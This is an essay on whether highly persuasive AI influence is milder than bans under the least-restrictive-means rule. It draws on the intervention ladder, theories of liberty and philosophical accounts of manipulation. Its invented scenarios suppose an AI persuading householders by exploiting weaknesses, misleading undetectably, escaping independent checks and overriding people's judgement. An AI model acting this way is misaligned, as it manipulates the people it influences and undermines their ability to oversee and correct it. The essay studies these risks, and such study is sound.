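# Whether superhuman persuasion and nudging count as less restrictive than coercion

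## Why are information and nudges usually ranked as milder than bans?

The least restrictive means rule is a principle of law and ethics for anyone who has power over other people. It requires them to choose, among the measures that would achieve a legitimate aim, the one that limits people's freedom least. If a leaflet would reduce smoking as much as a ban, a health ministry should not outlaw cigarettes. People who apply the rule usually roughly rank information as the mildest measure, followed by small changes in how options are presented, then taxes, then prohibition and force. They tend to rank persuasion as mild too, because talking to someone leaves the decision with them.

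That ranking developed around human influencers, whose leaflets go unread and whose arguments often fail. An AI system might be far more persuasive. Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change beliefs or choices more effectively than the best human persuaders can. It comes in degrees and need not be irresistible. Such influence might still count as mild, or it might amount to manipulation and be worse than an open ban. Settling this requires knowing why information and nudges were ranked as milder than bans in the first place.

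### The rule, and the condition attached to it

Judges in many countries test laws by proportionality review, a series of questions about whether a law limits a right more than its purpose justifies. One of these questions is the necessity test, which the Israeli jurist Aharon Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, equates with the requirement of less restrictive means. In a German case he describes, food regulations banned the sale of certain sweets that contained cocoa powder but consisted mainly of rice, to stop shoppers from buying them by mistake. The Constitutional Court accepted this purpose but rejected the ban, because a warning label would have protected shoppers equally well while restricting the manufacturers' freedom to trade far less.

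The label prevailed over the ban because it worked as well. On Barak's account, a milder measure displaces a harsher one only if it advances the purpose equally. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions made for people in England and Wales who cannot decide for themselves, similarly requires the decision-maker to consider whether a less restrictive way would achieve the purpose "as effectively". *Public health*, a 2007 ethics report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, sets a lower standard. It asks for the least intrusive means that still achieves "adequate effectiveness". A leaflet that works half as well as a ban could displace the ban under the Nuffield standard, if that is effective enough, but not under a standard of equal effectiveness.

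In *Snakes and Ladders* (2016), the public health ethicist Angus Dawson traces the rule to American case law on mental health care. The rule is still spreading in that field. The *Mental Health Act 2025* requires the code of practice for clinicians in England and Wales to include a principle of "least restriction", which means minimising limits on liberty as far as the patient's wellbeing and everyone's safety allow. The Act received Royal Assent in December 2025, but the Royal College of Psychiatrists warns in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) that it may take ten years to come fully into force. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission asks for the least possible restriction of a patient's "rights, dignity and autonomy" in its *Mental health and wellbeing principles guidance summary* (2025). This list includes more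 than liberty, and a treatment could restrict one item on it a little and another a lot, so "restrictive" may cover more than one thing.

### The ladder

The Israeli Supreme Court once told legislators to start on the lowest step and move up slowly until they reach the purpose. The Nuffield Council built a similar picture into a tool for health policy, the intervention ladder. It has eight rungs, here from the bottom up with the council's own examples:

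1. Do nothing, or only monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, as in campaigns for walking or for eating more fruit and vegetables.
3. Enable choice, with a stop-smoking programme or a cycle lane.
4. Change the default, so that a restaurant serves a healthier side dish as standard and chips on request.
5. Offer incentives, such as a tax break on bicycles for commuters.
6. Impose disincentives, such as cigarette taxes or a charge for driving into the city centre.
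7. Restrict choice, by taking unhealthy ingredients out of food or unhealthy food out of shops.
8. Eliminate choice, as when the state isolates infectious patients by compulsion.

The higher a measure sits on the intervention ladder, the stronger the justification a policy maker needs. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics did not mean this as a formula. Doing nothing also needs justification, since a country without speed limits has more deaths, and milder measures sometimes fail. Information campaigns urged British drivers to wear seatbelts, but use became nearly universal only after Parliament required it by law. In *Intervention ladder informs Lords behaviour change report*, the council's director later warned that the evidence might call for stronger measures from the start, and that even nudging, though low on the ladder, needs justification.

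The council's report discusses social marketing, which uses commercial marketing techniques for social goals such as persuading people to drink less or use condoms, but its ladder has no rung for persuasion. A reader would probably classify these campaigns as information. That may be close enough for posters and television spots, but it is a poor fit for a speaker who finds out what a particular listener doubts and answers those doubts.

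### Some terms

On the ladder, information means facts that people can use or ignore, such as the salt content on a tin of soup. A nudge changes how options are presented in order to steer choice, without removing any options or greatly changing the money or effort they take. For example, a restaurant might serve salad unless the diner asks for chips, or a pension scheme might enrol every worker but let anyone leave easily.

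Rational persuasion works by giving a person reasons and evidence to weigh. For example, a doctor might go through a patient's blood results, hear her objections and argue that she should give up drinking. Coercion gets someone to act by removing acceptable alternatives, typically through threats, penalties or force. A motorist who slows down to avoid a fine is responding to coercion. The Nuffield Council's list of coercive measures already familiar in Britain includes speed limits and the noise clauses in tenancy agreements. A ban is coercive because breaking it carries a penalty.

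Manipulation is harder to define, and the ladder has no rung for it either. Roughly, it is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that subverts or exploits a person's decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who makes Tonya feel guilty about preferring something he would rather she didn't do. But if what Tonya prefers is seriously immoral, the entry adds, making her feel guilty may not be manipulation at all, and an influencer who wants to stop a harm will always be tempted to think so. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and calls distinguishing it from persuasion and coercion both important and difficult. According to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation, and its exact definition remains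 in dispute.

### Why the lower rungs look gentle

Suppose an AI wants 1,000 people to stop a harmful practice, such as burning plastic waste in their gardens. It has four options. It can inform them with a leaflet about the fumes. It can change a default by having the waste collection service enrol every household that doesn't opt out. It can talk to each person for as long as they care to listen. Or it can get the local authority to ban garden fires and fine people who light them.

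The leaflet takes nothing away from anyone. The default takes away very little, since a household can keep burning its rubbish by filling in a form. Under the ban, the household could still physically burn its rubbish, but it would face a fine, and most people would not call that having the option.

The AI could also be wrong, either because it has misread the research on fumes or because the research doesn't apply to this district. If so, a leaflet wastes a few minutes of reading, and a sceptical reader can look the matter up. A default puts people to the trouble of opting out. A ban binds everybody until someone repeals it, and it also tends to hide the mistake, because people can no longer see others burn waste without ill effect.

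Information and nudges also let people carry on if their situation differs from the rest. Say 40 of the 1,000 live on remote farms that no collection lorry reaches, and their alternatives are worse than a fire. They know this, but the AI may not. Given a leaflet or a default, the 40 carry on while most of their neighbours stop, and nobody has to identify the exceptions in advance. A ban would apply to them too, unless whoever drafted it thought to exempt them.

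The drawback of milder measures is that they rely on individuals to act, and some people never do. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford points out that people must exercise more agency to benefit from measures lower on the ladder, which is why smoke-free rules can do more for health equality than warnings on packets. The Nuffield Council reports that better-off groups took up anti-smoking and dietary advice faster than poorer ones.

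That is also what makes them mild. A mistaken leaflet does little harm because readers can ignore it, and the default spares the farms because farmers do opt out. Both arguments depend on a fair number of people not going along with the message or the default.

### Two objections to the ladder

*Playing twister on the stairs*, a recent defence of public health, acknowledges a growing literature that questions the ladder's usefulness. Two of the objections matter a good deal for where persuasion ranks on the ladder.

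Dawson argues that the ladder contradicts the report it comes from. On the report's pluralist view, policy makers should care about liberty, health, fairness, effectiveness and cost, but the ladder ranks measures by liberty alone. If alcohol use is rising in a country, a policy maker who follows the ladder starts by doing nothing, then tries information, and climbs one rung after each failure. A pluralist weighs all the measures against all these values from the start, and may find that information does little, that higher prices fall hardest on the poor, and that shorter opening hours, a high rung, are both more effective and fairer. Dawson thinks the ladder is useful only to a libertarian, for whom liberty is all that matters.

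He also doubts that the rungs are in the right order. The ladder ranks a cycle lane above a leaflet, although a cycle lane restricts nobody. It also ranks taxing tobacco above paying smokers to quit, and he sees no reason why a disincentive should interfere more than an incentive. He finds only "a vague idea" that some things are more restrictive than others, and no metric that would settle the order. He notes that critics of nudging would dispute its low rank.

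The charge of contradiction seems too strong as a criticism of the text, since the council describes the ladder as an aid to comparison and says outright that benefits count as well. It is fairer as a criticism of how politicians have used the ladder. Dawson says the British coalition government cited it in support of voluntary deals with industry and an information-based policy. His own remedy, weighing all the values together, may also have a drawback. The experimental paper *Necessity or balancing* found that asking whether less restrictive means exist led to greater protection of rights in policy decisions than balancing benefit against harm did. That is some reason to keep the narrow question. But answering it requires a way to tell which of two measures is more restrictive, and Dawson's complaint has force on that point.

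Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, object to ranking "do nothing" as the least intrusive option. If every step up the ladder reduces freedom, then people are most autonomous when everyone leaves them alone. They argue that this is an extreme form of "negative liberty", the view that freedom is the absence of interference, and that other accounts of autonomy are better, both in general and for public health. They propose a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can either add to autonomy or subtract from it. They also claim that some interventions add to autonomy even under John Stuart Mill's classic version of negative liberty.

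This looks right for the easy cases. A smoker who wants to quit and can't is more in charge of her life with a stop-smoking programme than without one. A household that didn't know about the fumes decides better after reading the leaflet, and it would be odd to count that as a small loss of freedom outweighed by the health benefit. The two-sided ladder also treats persuasion differently from the council's ladder, which, if it includes persuasion at all, ranks it as a minor intrusion near the bottom. On the two-sided ladder, a conversation that sets out the evidence would count as a gain, while one that plays on a householder's dread of what the neighbours think could count as a loss, and the scheme sets no limit on how large that loss might be.

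### The question

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leaflet gets 100 of the 1,000 people to stop, the default 400, and the ban 950. Human volunteers going door to door would get 150 to stop. The rule is easy to apply with numbers like these. If the aim requires nearly everyone to stop, no milder measure is enough, and the local authority may consider a ban. If 400 is enough, it should change the default.

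Suppose the AI's conversations also get 950 people to stop. The conversations then achieve the purpose as well as the ban does, so they pass even Barak's strict version of the condition. They carry no penalty, and anyone may end their conversation. The usual ranking therefore counts them as milder than the ban, so the rule requires the authority to let the AI talk to everyone and leave the law unchanged.

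Much depends on who the other 50 are. They might be the 40 farms and ten stubborn people, in which case the conversations separated the exceptions from the rest, as a mild measure should. Or the farmers might have stopped too, against their own interests, and the 50 are the people who never answered the door. Then the conversations have stopped nearly everyone the ban would have stopped, including the farmers, and there is no law to challenge or repeal. Does influence that strong still count as less restrictive than the ban? If not, what has it restricted, given that every option is still open?

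## What makes one way of influencing people more restrictive than another?

Restrictiveness can be measured by how many options an influence takes away. By that measure, a persuader who leaves every option open restricts nobody, however many people change their minds. Some philosophers instead consider how easily a person could refuse, others whether the influence impairs the way she decides, and others whether she lives under an unaccountable power. A prison sentence is more restrictive than a leaflet by all of these measures, but they give different results for a very strong persuader.

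### Options removed or made costly

The most familiar measure comes from the tradition of negative liberty. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) described political liberty as the area within which a person can act unobstructed by others, so a person is freer when that area is wider. Only other people can shrink it, so being unable to jump more than ten feet in the air doesn't make someone unfree.

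A householder can still burn her rubbish under a ban, but an enforced ban removes one of her combinations of actions. Two later theorists of negative liberty, Ian Carter in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and Matthew Kramer in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), look at such combinations. Before the ban, she could burn her rubbish and keep her £200. If the council enforces the ban, she can do either but not both. A default removes much less, perhaps only the combination of burning rubbish and never filling in a form, and a conversation that she can leave at any time removes nothing.

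The American philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed threats in a similar way. According to the course handout *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), he held that a coercer removes the option of both refusing and escaping the threatened harm. He measured the pressure of a threat by how much worse the threatened person considers the harm than complying.

Suppose the fine is £200, and giving up fires would cost a typical household £50 in time and trouble. The pressure on that household is £150, so it stops lighting fires. For a remote farm, giving up fires might cost £400. The pressure there is minus £200, so the farmer lights the fire and pays the fine. A fine therefore lets some of the people with the strongest reasons to light fires continue, although it leaves them poorer and makes them lawbreakers.

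Counting options works less well when an influence changes what people want. *Isaiah Berlin on Negative Freedom*, a libertarian critique in Mises Daily, recounts that the first version of Berlin's essay defined liberty as the area within which a man can do what he wants, and that he later withdrew this wording. If freedom meant having one's desires satisfied, a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them out of the desires he had decided not to satisfy. The essay describes such a ruler, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who gets people to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. Berlin calls the result "the very antithesis of political freedom", even though they may feel free.

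Under his new wording, freedom depended on what people could do without obstruction, whether or not they wanted to do it. Conditioning therefore no longer counts as liberation, but it doesn't obviously count as a restriction either. If the tyrant opens the border and trains everyone not to want to leave, his subjects have as many options as anyone. One could reply that an option isn't really open to a person who can no longer bring herself to take it. That seems right for a severe phobia, but it shifts the question from which options exist to how hard they are to choose.

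### Feinberg's spectrum of force

Feinberg also described a spectrum of techniques for getting someone to act, from the most forceful to the least. It begins with compulsion, such as a locked door or an irresistible grip, which leaves no alternative. Compulsive pressure is next, and a person can resist it with difficulty. Coercion leaves the victim a choice but makes one alternative unacceptable, as when a gunman demands your money or your life. Coercive pressure is a threat that the victim might still defy. Manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests follow.

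This looks much like the intervention ladder, with persuasion close to the gentle end. But Feinberg also divided the spectrum into forcing people to act and merely getting them to act. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he put the dividing line "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale", rather than immediately below coercion.

Calling a technique persuasion doesn't settle whether it is forcing. This matters because, according to the handout, only forcing techniques make the resulting act less voluntary. Feinberg's subtraction can't identify which conversations are forcing, since a conversation carries no threat and so has no penalty to count. Something other than a penalty has to distinguish a forceful conversation from an ordinary one.

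### How easily a person could refuse

One possible answer is how much the influence controls the person. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp place influences on a range from fully controlling to fully noncontrolling. They consider coercion always controlling and persuasion never controlling, because the persuaded person willingly accepts the reasons. Many influences fall in between, as in an example from their book with Nancy King. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Refusing would be awkward for him, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

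Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, used this range to decide which nudges preserve freedom of choice. He argued that a nudge must keep every option open and also be easily resistible, meaning that a person who doesn't want to go along can avoid it with little effort. To do that, she must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers. The nudge must also not put her in circumstances that undermine either ability, as time pressure, fatigue, stress, distraction and deference to authority can.

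Saghai describes a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. A viewer can resist it, but not easily, so Saghai doesn't count it as a nudge. He calls influences of this kind "behavioural prods". They can use the same techniques as nudges and leave the same options open, but they are substantially controlling.

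Saghai's clearest case of a prod is an experiment in which investigators suggested to volunteers that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. The volunteers formed false memories, and afterwards said they liked asparagus more and would pay more for it. Bovens, in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, objected that people can easily recognise the pressure in such a suggestion. Saghai (2013), in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, replied that the investigators had disguised it by presenting their questionnaires as research on food preferences and personality. Saghai's reply seems stronger than the objection, because volunteers who think they are filling in a personality survey have no reason to be on their guard.

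In Saghai's classification, rational persuasion is fully noncontrolling, which makes it less restrictive than even a nudge. But he reserves the term for cases in which the listener is in a position to judge the reasons on their merits, and we would need to find out whether the 1,000 householders are. He also judges resistibility by the average member of the target group. That standard is sensible for a poster, which is the same for everyone who sees it, but it suits an AI less well if the AI adapts each conversation to one listener, who may be tired, lonely or unusually trusting.

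### Damage to how a person decides

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which reduces people's options, from manipulation, which does not. He thought manipulation instead "perverts" the process by which people come to their decisions, preferences and goals. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) draw a similar distinction and add that manipulation damages this process covertly.

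Robert Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* compares changing people's circumstances to herding cattle, and influencing them from the inside to riding a horse. A council that fines people for garden fires is herding, because it changes a householder's circumstances and leaves her judgement alone. She knows what the council wants and what the fine is, and she can obey the rule while thinking it idiotic. If the council had instead perverted her decision-making, it would have changed that opinion too.

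On this measure, an open ban does well, and often better than a default, which works partly because people don't think about it. A ban can still do some harm, since a threat can frighten someone so badly that she can't think, and a rule that lasts for decades may change what people regard as normal. But most adults can obey a speed limit and still judge whether it is sensible.

Oliver (2023) uses "autonomy", "freedom" and "liberty" interchangeably to cover both the ability to think and the ability to act, so on his usage an influence that damages a person's thinking restricts her liberty. He reports that Julian Le Grand and Bill New separate the two, holding that a person can lose autonomy, the capacity to think and decide for herself, while her freedom from physical constraints stays intact. On their usage, such an influence restricts autonomy rather than liberty, and a rule that protects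 only liberty would not cover it.

Raz's contrast separates two kinds of interference but gives no way to compare their severity. Nobody has a convincing way to measure, for example, how many options a person would have to lose before the loss was as bad as a groundless feeling of guilt. Dawson found much the same problem with the ladder.

### Subjection to unchecked power

Berlin noticed that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects freer than a meddling democracy would, because negative liberty, as he defined it, depends on how much of people's lives is controlled and not on who controls it. Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of the republican theory of freedom, holds that those subjects aren't free. Pettit thinks a person is unfree if someone has the power to interfere with her at will, without having to answer for it or consider her interests, as Il Sole 24 Ore's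 *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* explains. He calls this power domination, and the despot has it even when he leaves his subjects alone.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) also defines interference broadly: one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Under this definition, an AI that lies about the fumes interferes with the householder as surely as a council that fines her. An AI that tells her the truth doesn't interfere, but it may still dominate her if it could mislead her whenever it chose and nobody could detect or stop it. Removing that domination would take outside checks on the AI, whatever it says in the conversation.

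A council that bans fires has power too, but residents can complain, campaign for repeal and vote the councillors out. A strong persuader might weaken that kind of check because it can persuade the same people who are supposed to object to it.

The protection against the council is also far from complete. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. The 40 remote farms are in roughly that individual's position. They can campaign, but the other 960 households can outvote them every time. The chance to seek repeal makes the council more accountable for the ban, but it doesn't make the ban fair to the farms.

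### A ban, a default and a persuader

The following new figures for the 1,000 people who burn plastic waste are invented. If the council openly bans the practice, with a £200 fine and the usual opportunities to campaign for repeal, 850 people obey. If it instead enrols everyone in a waste collection by default, 30 people stop. If an AI talks to each of them while every option stays open, 990 stop.

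| Measure of restriction | Ban (850 stop) | Default (30 stop) | Persuader (990 stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options removed or made costly | High: burning now risks a fine | Very low: opting out takes a form | None |
| Difficulty of refusing | High: refusal may cost £200 | Very low | Unclear: only 10 refuse, but refusing costs nothing |
| Damage to how people decide | Low: people weigh a known penalty | Low: a few may stop without much thought | None if the AI gives sound reasons, severe if it exploits weaknesses |
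| Subjection to unchecked power | Moderate: voters can remove the councillors | Low if residents can object to the scheme | Severe if nobody can check or stop the AI |

The usual ranking, which considers only people's options, has the persuader as the mildest of the three, followed by the default and then the ban. The order reverses if the AI exploits people's weaknesses and we rank by damage to their decision-making. The ban is then the mildest because it leaves everyone's judgement alone, the default is slightly worse, and the persuader is by far the worst. If the AI answers to nobody, ranking by unchecked power also swaps the ban and the persuader compared with the usual ranking.

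If the AI gives sound reasons to people who can assess them, and someone independent can inspect and stop it, the AI is no worse than the ban on any row except perhaps the difficulty of refusing. The usual ranking then holds even though 990 people stopped, but that figure is also compatible with the opposite ranking.

The table also leaves out how much the freedom in question matters. Saghai would strongly protect choices that help determine the broad shape of a person's life, such as whether to have children. For the many everyday choices that don't, he thinks a public health authority may use more controlling means without extra justification, so the least restrictive means rule doesn't apply. Lighting a garden fire is surely an everyday choice, so on this view the ban removes a freedom that matters little, even though by one measure it takes a lot away from people.

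The persuader may affect more than what people do in their gardens. If it gets them to stop by making them distrust their own judgement, they will carry that distrust into choices that do shape their lives, which won't happen if it only corrects a mistake about fumes.

### Does a high success rate show control?

The persuader's row for difficulty of refusing is the hardest to fill in. Under the ban, 150 people refused, although it might cost them £200. Only ten refused the AI, although refusing was free. This may seem to show that the AI had more control over people than the council did.

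An influence can work on nearly everyone without controlling them. A sound proof, such as one of Euclid's, convinces nearly everyone who understands it, but we don't think Euclid controlled his readers. On the rationalist view of freedom, as Berlin describes it, the proof is part of a mathematician's free exercise of his own reasoning. Saghai points out that we may call a good argument irresistible without meaning that the person who presents it puts irresistible pressure on anyone.

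Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, makes a related complaint about the range from controlling to noncontrolling influences. He asks whether people could easily resist an influence and yet virtually always choose not to. He also argues that the mechanism of an influence matters for freedom, not its degree of control. Even if rewards work better than penalties, that doesn't make them worse for freedom. If an AI offered every household £5,000 to stop burning plastic, it might well persuade 990 of them, but it would be strange to say that the offer restricted them more than a fine would.

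Wertheimer is right that an influence can be effective without being restrictive. But resistibility can still be a criterion for restrictiveness if it means whether people could have refused if they had had reason to, not how many complied. Euclid's readers accept his proof, but it is resistible in this sense because they would have objected if a line hadn't followed.

Saghai's wording has to be changed to express this. His test is whether a person could easily refuse "if she did not want to" comply. Wertheimer asks what happens when the influence changes what she wants. He imagines a man with diabetes who ignores advice to exercise until someone tells him that the disease may cause impotence, and then he wants to exercise. If we go by his wants after the conversation, no successful persuader ever controls anyone, because everyone who gives in now wants to. But even a true and relevant warning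 starts to look like control if we go by what he wanted beforehand. Saghai also concedes that the test in his original article doesn't apply to people who had no view to begin with, which may include householders who have never thought about fumes.

A better test is whether the listener would have refused if she had had good reason to. In principle, one could find out by giving the persuader a bad case to argue. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two AIs each get 990 people to stop burning plastic when the fumes are dangerous. Now suppose the fumes are harmless, and each AI argues for the same conclusion as skilfully as it can. The first gets only 80 people to stop, because the others ask for evidence and find it weak. The second gets 970. Both AIs did equally well with the good case, but people could resist the first when they had reason to, and hardly anyone could resist the second.

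Someone other than the AI should decide what counts as a good reason. Berlin warned against equating what a person would choose if he were wiser with what he actually chooses, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". An AI that was certain about the fumes could decide that no rational person would refuse, and then count all 990 conversions as exercises of reason. Saghai's account of rational persuasion offers some protection, because it requires the listener to reach her conclusion by reliable thinking given her own values and preferences.

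The 40 farms provide a test that doesn't depend on a hypothetical case. They have good reason to keep burning, because their alternatives are worse than a fire. Only ten people refused the AI, so at least 30 of these farms must have stopped. Perhaps the AI found them an alternative they hadn't thought of, so they no longer had the same reason to continue. If it didn't, it persuaded at least 30 farms to stop when they had good reason not to. Under the ban, all 40 could have been among the 150 who kept burning and risked the fine.

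## When does a nudge or an argument become manipulation?

An AI that makes up a story about a poisoned child to frighten a householder out of burning plastic is manipulating her. It is less clear whether the AI is manipulating her if it tells her only true things but picks the ones most likely to move her, or if it mentions in passing that her neighbours have stopped. This matters because a conversation that damages the way she makes decisions may not be milder than a ban. Philosophers have offered at least half a dozen accounts of where manipulation begins, and nearly all of them fit some familiar example poorly.

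### Going around a person's reason

The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising, as people commonly imagine it, fits this account. A message flashes past too quickly for a cinema audience to notice and makes them want a cola. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the real technique almost certainly has nothing like this power. If it did, it would clearly be manipulation, because the audience's reasoning would play no part in what they bought.

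Hardly anything else that people call manipulation works this way, because someone who gives in to charm, nagging or an exaggerated sales pitch is still thinking about what to do. A looser definition, covering any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's thinking, would cover too much. Gruesome pictures of the effects of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. Few people would call it manipulation when a candidate wears a suit to an interview, though one morning's clothes can't justify the impression they create. Some feelings, such as fear of toxic fumes, are surely part of reason. But if we count suitable feelings as part of reason, we have to work out which appeals to feeling are suitable, which is close to the question we started with.

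Massimo Renzo also connects manipulation with reason, but in the opposite way. He thinks a manipulator needs her target's ability to respond to reasons and exploits it. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello and relies on him to draw the wrong conclusion. Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons so that they fall short, either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. Suppose someone spreads a false rumour about council inspectors to scare a householder into giving up fires, and it works. That person has manipulated her, even though the fumes gave her a good reason to stop.

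Renzo's account depends on which reasons count. Candidates include moral reasons and reasons of self-interest, and the choice between them matters when an influencer wants to stop a harm. An AI that makes a householder feel guilty about her neighbour's asthma may be helping her respond to moral reasons, if those count. But if only her own interests count, the AI is leading her away from the relevant reasons.

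### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition depends on awareness, not rationality. In their longer article on online manipulation, they imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of her until she has one. Another group, knowing that she worries about her weight, quietly shares articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink.

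Surprisingly, they think only the second group manipulates her. She can see what the first group is doing, so she can take it into account or guard against it. The second group uses relevant articles to get her to make what she herself considers the better decision, but she would later find that other people had planned a decision she had thought was her own.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the word "nudge" with the economist Richard Thaler, objects that it is hard to say what people must know about an influence for it not to be hidden. Must smokers know the psychology behind the pictures on cigarette packets, for example? Susser and colleagues reply that people need only guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the same pictures so that smokers would turn to drink instead, they would be a hidden influence.

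The usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. Anne Barnhill describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels extremely guilty and cancels the trip. The father hides nothing, yet it seems natural to say that he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues disagree. They argue that he coerced her if she couldn't resist the guilt, and that she simply acted on bad reasons if she could.

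Neither half of this reply is convincing. Coercion normally takes away acceptable alternatives, and the daughter could still catch her flight. "Bad reasons" is also a poor description of what moves people who give in to this kind of pressure. A father who buys his son a phone after a month of nagging may have a good reason, which is that he wants some peace.

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds the example of a marketing expert approaching thirty who sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why the companies do it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride does the same thing whether or not the buyer notices, so it seems odd that the buyer's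 noticing should determine whether the salesman manipulated them. This objection seems weaker than the examples, because we can say that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, just as a thief can fail to steal anything, and we can still blame him for trying.

### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

Iago also leaves Othello with beliefs and feelings that don't fit the facts. Noggle's 1996 paper based a theory on this kind of trickery. In this theory, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of three ideals: true beliefs, attention to what matters for the choice, and emotions that suit the situation. Claudia Mills says a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill adds that influence is manipulative only if falling short of the ideals typically doesn't serve the target's interests, or probably doesn't in the circumstances.

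Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether to judge influence by what the influencer believes, as Mills does, or by the facts. Suppose an AI has misread the research and sincerely warns a householder about fumes that are harmless. Mills's standard treats this as an honest mistake, but the AI may count as a manipulator by the factual standard because it gave her a faulty belief, which seems harsh. Mills's standard has an odd result too, because it counts an influencer as a manipulator for offering a good reason that they privately think is worthless.

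The view that manipulation is trickery doesn't account for nagging. The boy who asks for a phone every evening hides nothing and creates no false beliefs. Other philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that is too weak to be coercion. This fits nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, but Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even that claim may be too broad, because a small charge for a carrier bag puts some pressure on shoppers without manipulating them. Joel Rudinow suggests that pressure is manipulative when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

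Rudinow defines manipulation as either deception or playing on a weakness. His definition covers most of the examples but leaves out what the two have in common. In his 2025 book, Noggle proposes that both work by getting people to make mistakes. A trick gives someone a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets her to act akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. That describes the father well if he thinks the phone will harm his son and buys it anyway. If he thinks the phone will do less harm than another month of rows, he has made no obvious mistake, yet his son still seems to have manipulated him.

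Klenk looks at the influencer instead of the target. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if she meets two conditions:

- She aims for another person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring it about.
- She disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk counts parents as manipulators if they use whatever gets a child to bed, even when they know the child has good reason to go. He says the same of officials who nudge people for their own good by whatever method works best. He means this as a description, not a criticism, and suspects that such influence is often permissible, especially with young children.

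His definition easily covers guilt trips and targeted advertising, but it is very broad, and he accepts that coercion may be a kind of manipulation. Under this definition, a council that openly fines people for garden fires, without caring whether the fine teaches them anything about fumes, would be manipulating them. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether manipulation is milder than a ban, because the ban itself could be manipulation.

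It may be a mistake to look for one definition of manipulation. In his 2025 book, Cohen argues that the word names a cluster of cases that resemble one another more or less closely, and that we see them as manipulation because of the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits better the more an influencer gets inside someone's head, exploits her weaknesses, hides what he is doing, causes effects she doesn't want, or departs from what she would expect in the situation. On this view, manipulation has no sharp boundary, and much of it is harmless, such as putting a nervous guest at ease.

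Cohen's view is a bigger problem for a regulator, who needs a boundary to write a rule against manipulation, than for someone comparing a conversation with a ban. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics we can often skip the definition, identify the feature of an influence that people object to, and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Someone making the comparison could do this for each of Cohen's features in turn.

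### Four nudges

Four examples illustrate the question. The first is a label that gives the salt content of a tin of soup. In the second, a surgeon who thinks his patient should have an operation tells her that 90% of patients survive it. He could have said that 10% die, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The third is a pension scheme that enrols new workers by default but lets them opt out. The fourth is a canteen where the manager has put fruit at eye level and crisps lower down.

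Here is how the definitions apply to them:

| Manipulation is... | Label | Survival rate | Default | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing conscious reasoning | No | Yes, if the wording sways her unnoticed | Yes, for workers who never think about it | Yes, for diners who just reach out |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes, if she couldn't easily spot it | No, if the form explains the scheme | Only if diners couldn't easily guess the purpose |
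| Trickery | No | Yes, if it makes her too hopeful | No, unless workers think they must stay | Unlikely |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Causing mistakes (Noggle 2025) | No | Yes, if it makes her too hopeful | Yes, if it relies on workers who mean to leave but put it off | Unlikely |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | No, if it aims to inform | Yes, if the surgeon only wants her consent | Yes, if the designer only wants people enrolled | Yes, if the manager only wants fruit eaten |
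| Exploiting reason (Renzo) | No | Yes, if he means the wording to decide it | Perhaps, if it relies on inertia | Perhaps, if it relies on inattention |
| A cluster (Cohen) | Barely | More than the others | Slightly | Slightly |

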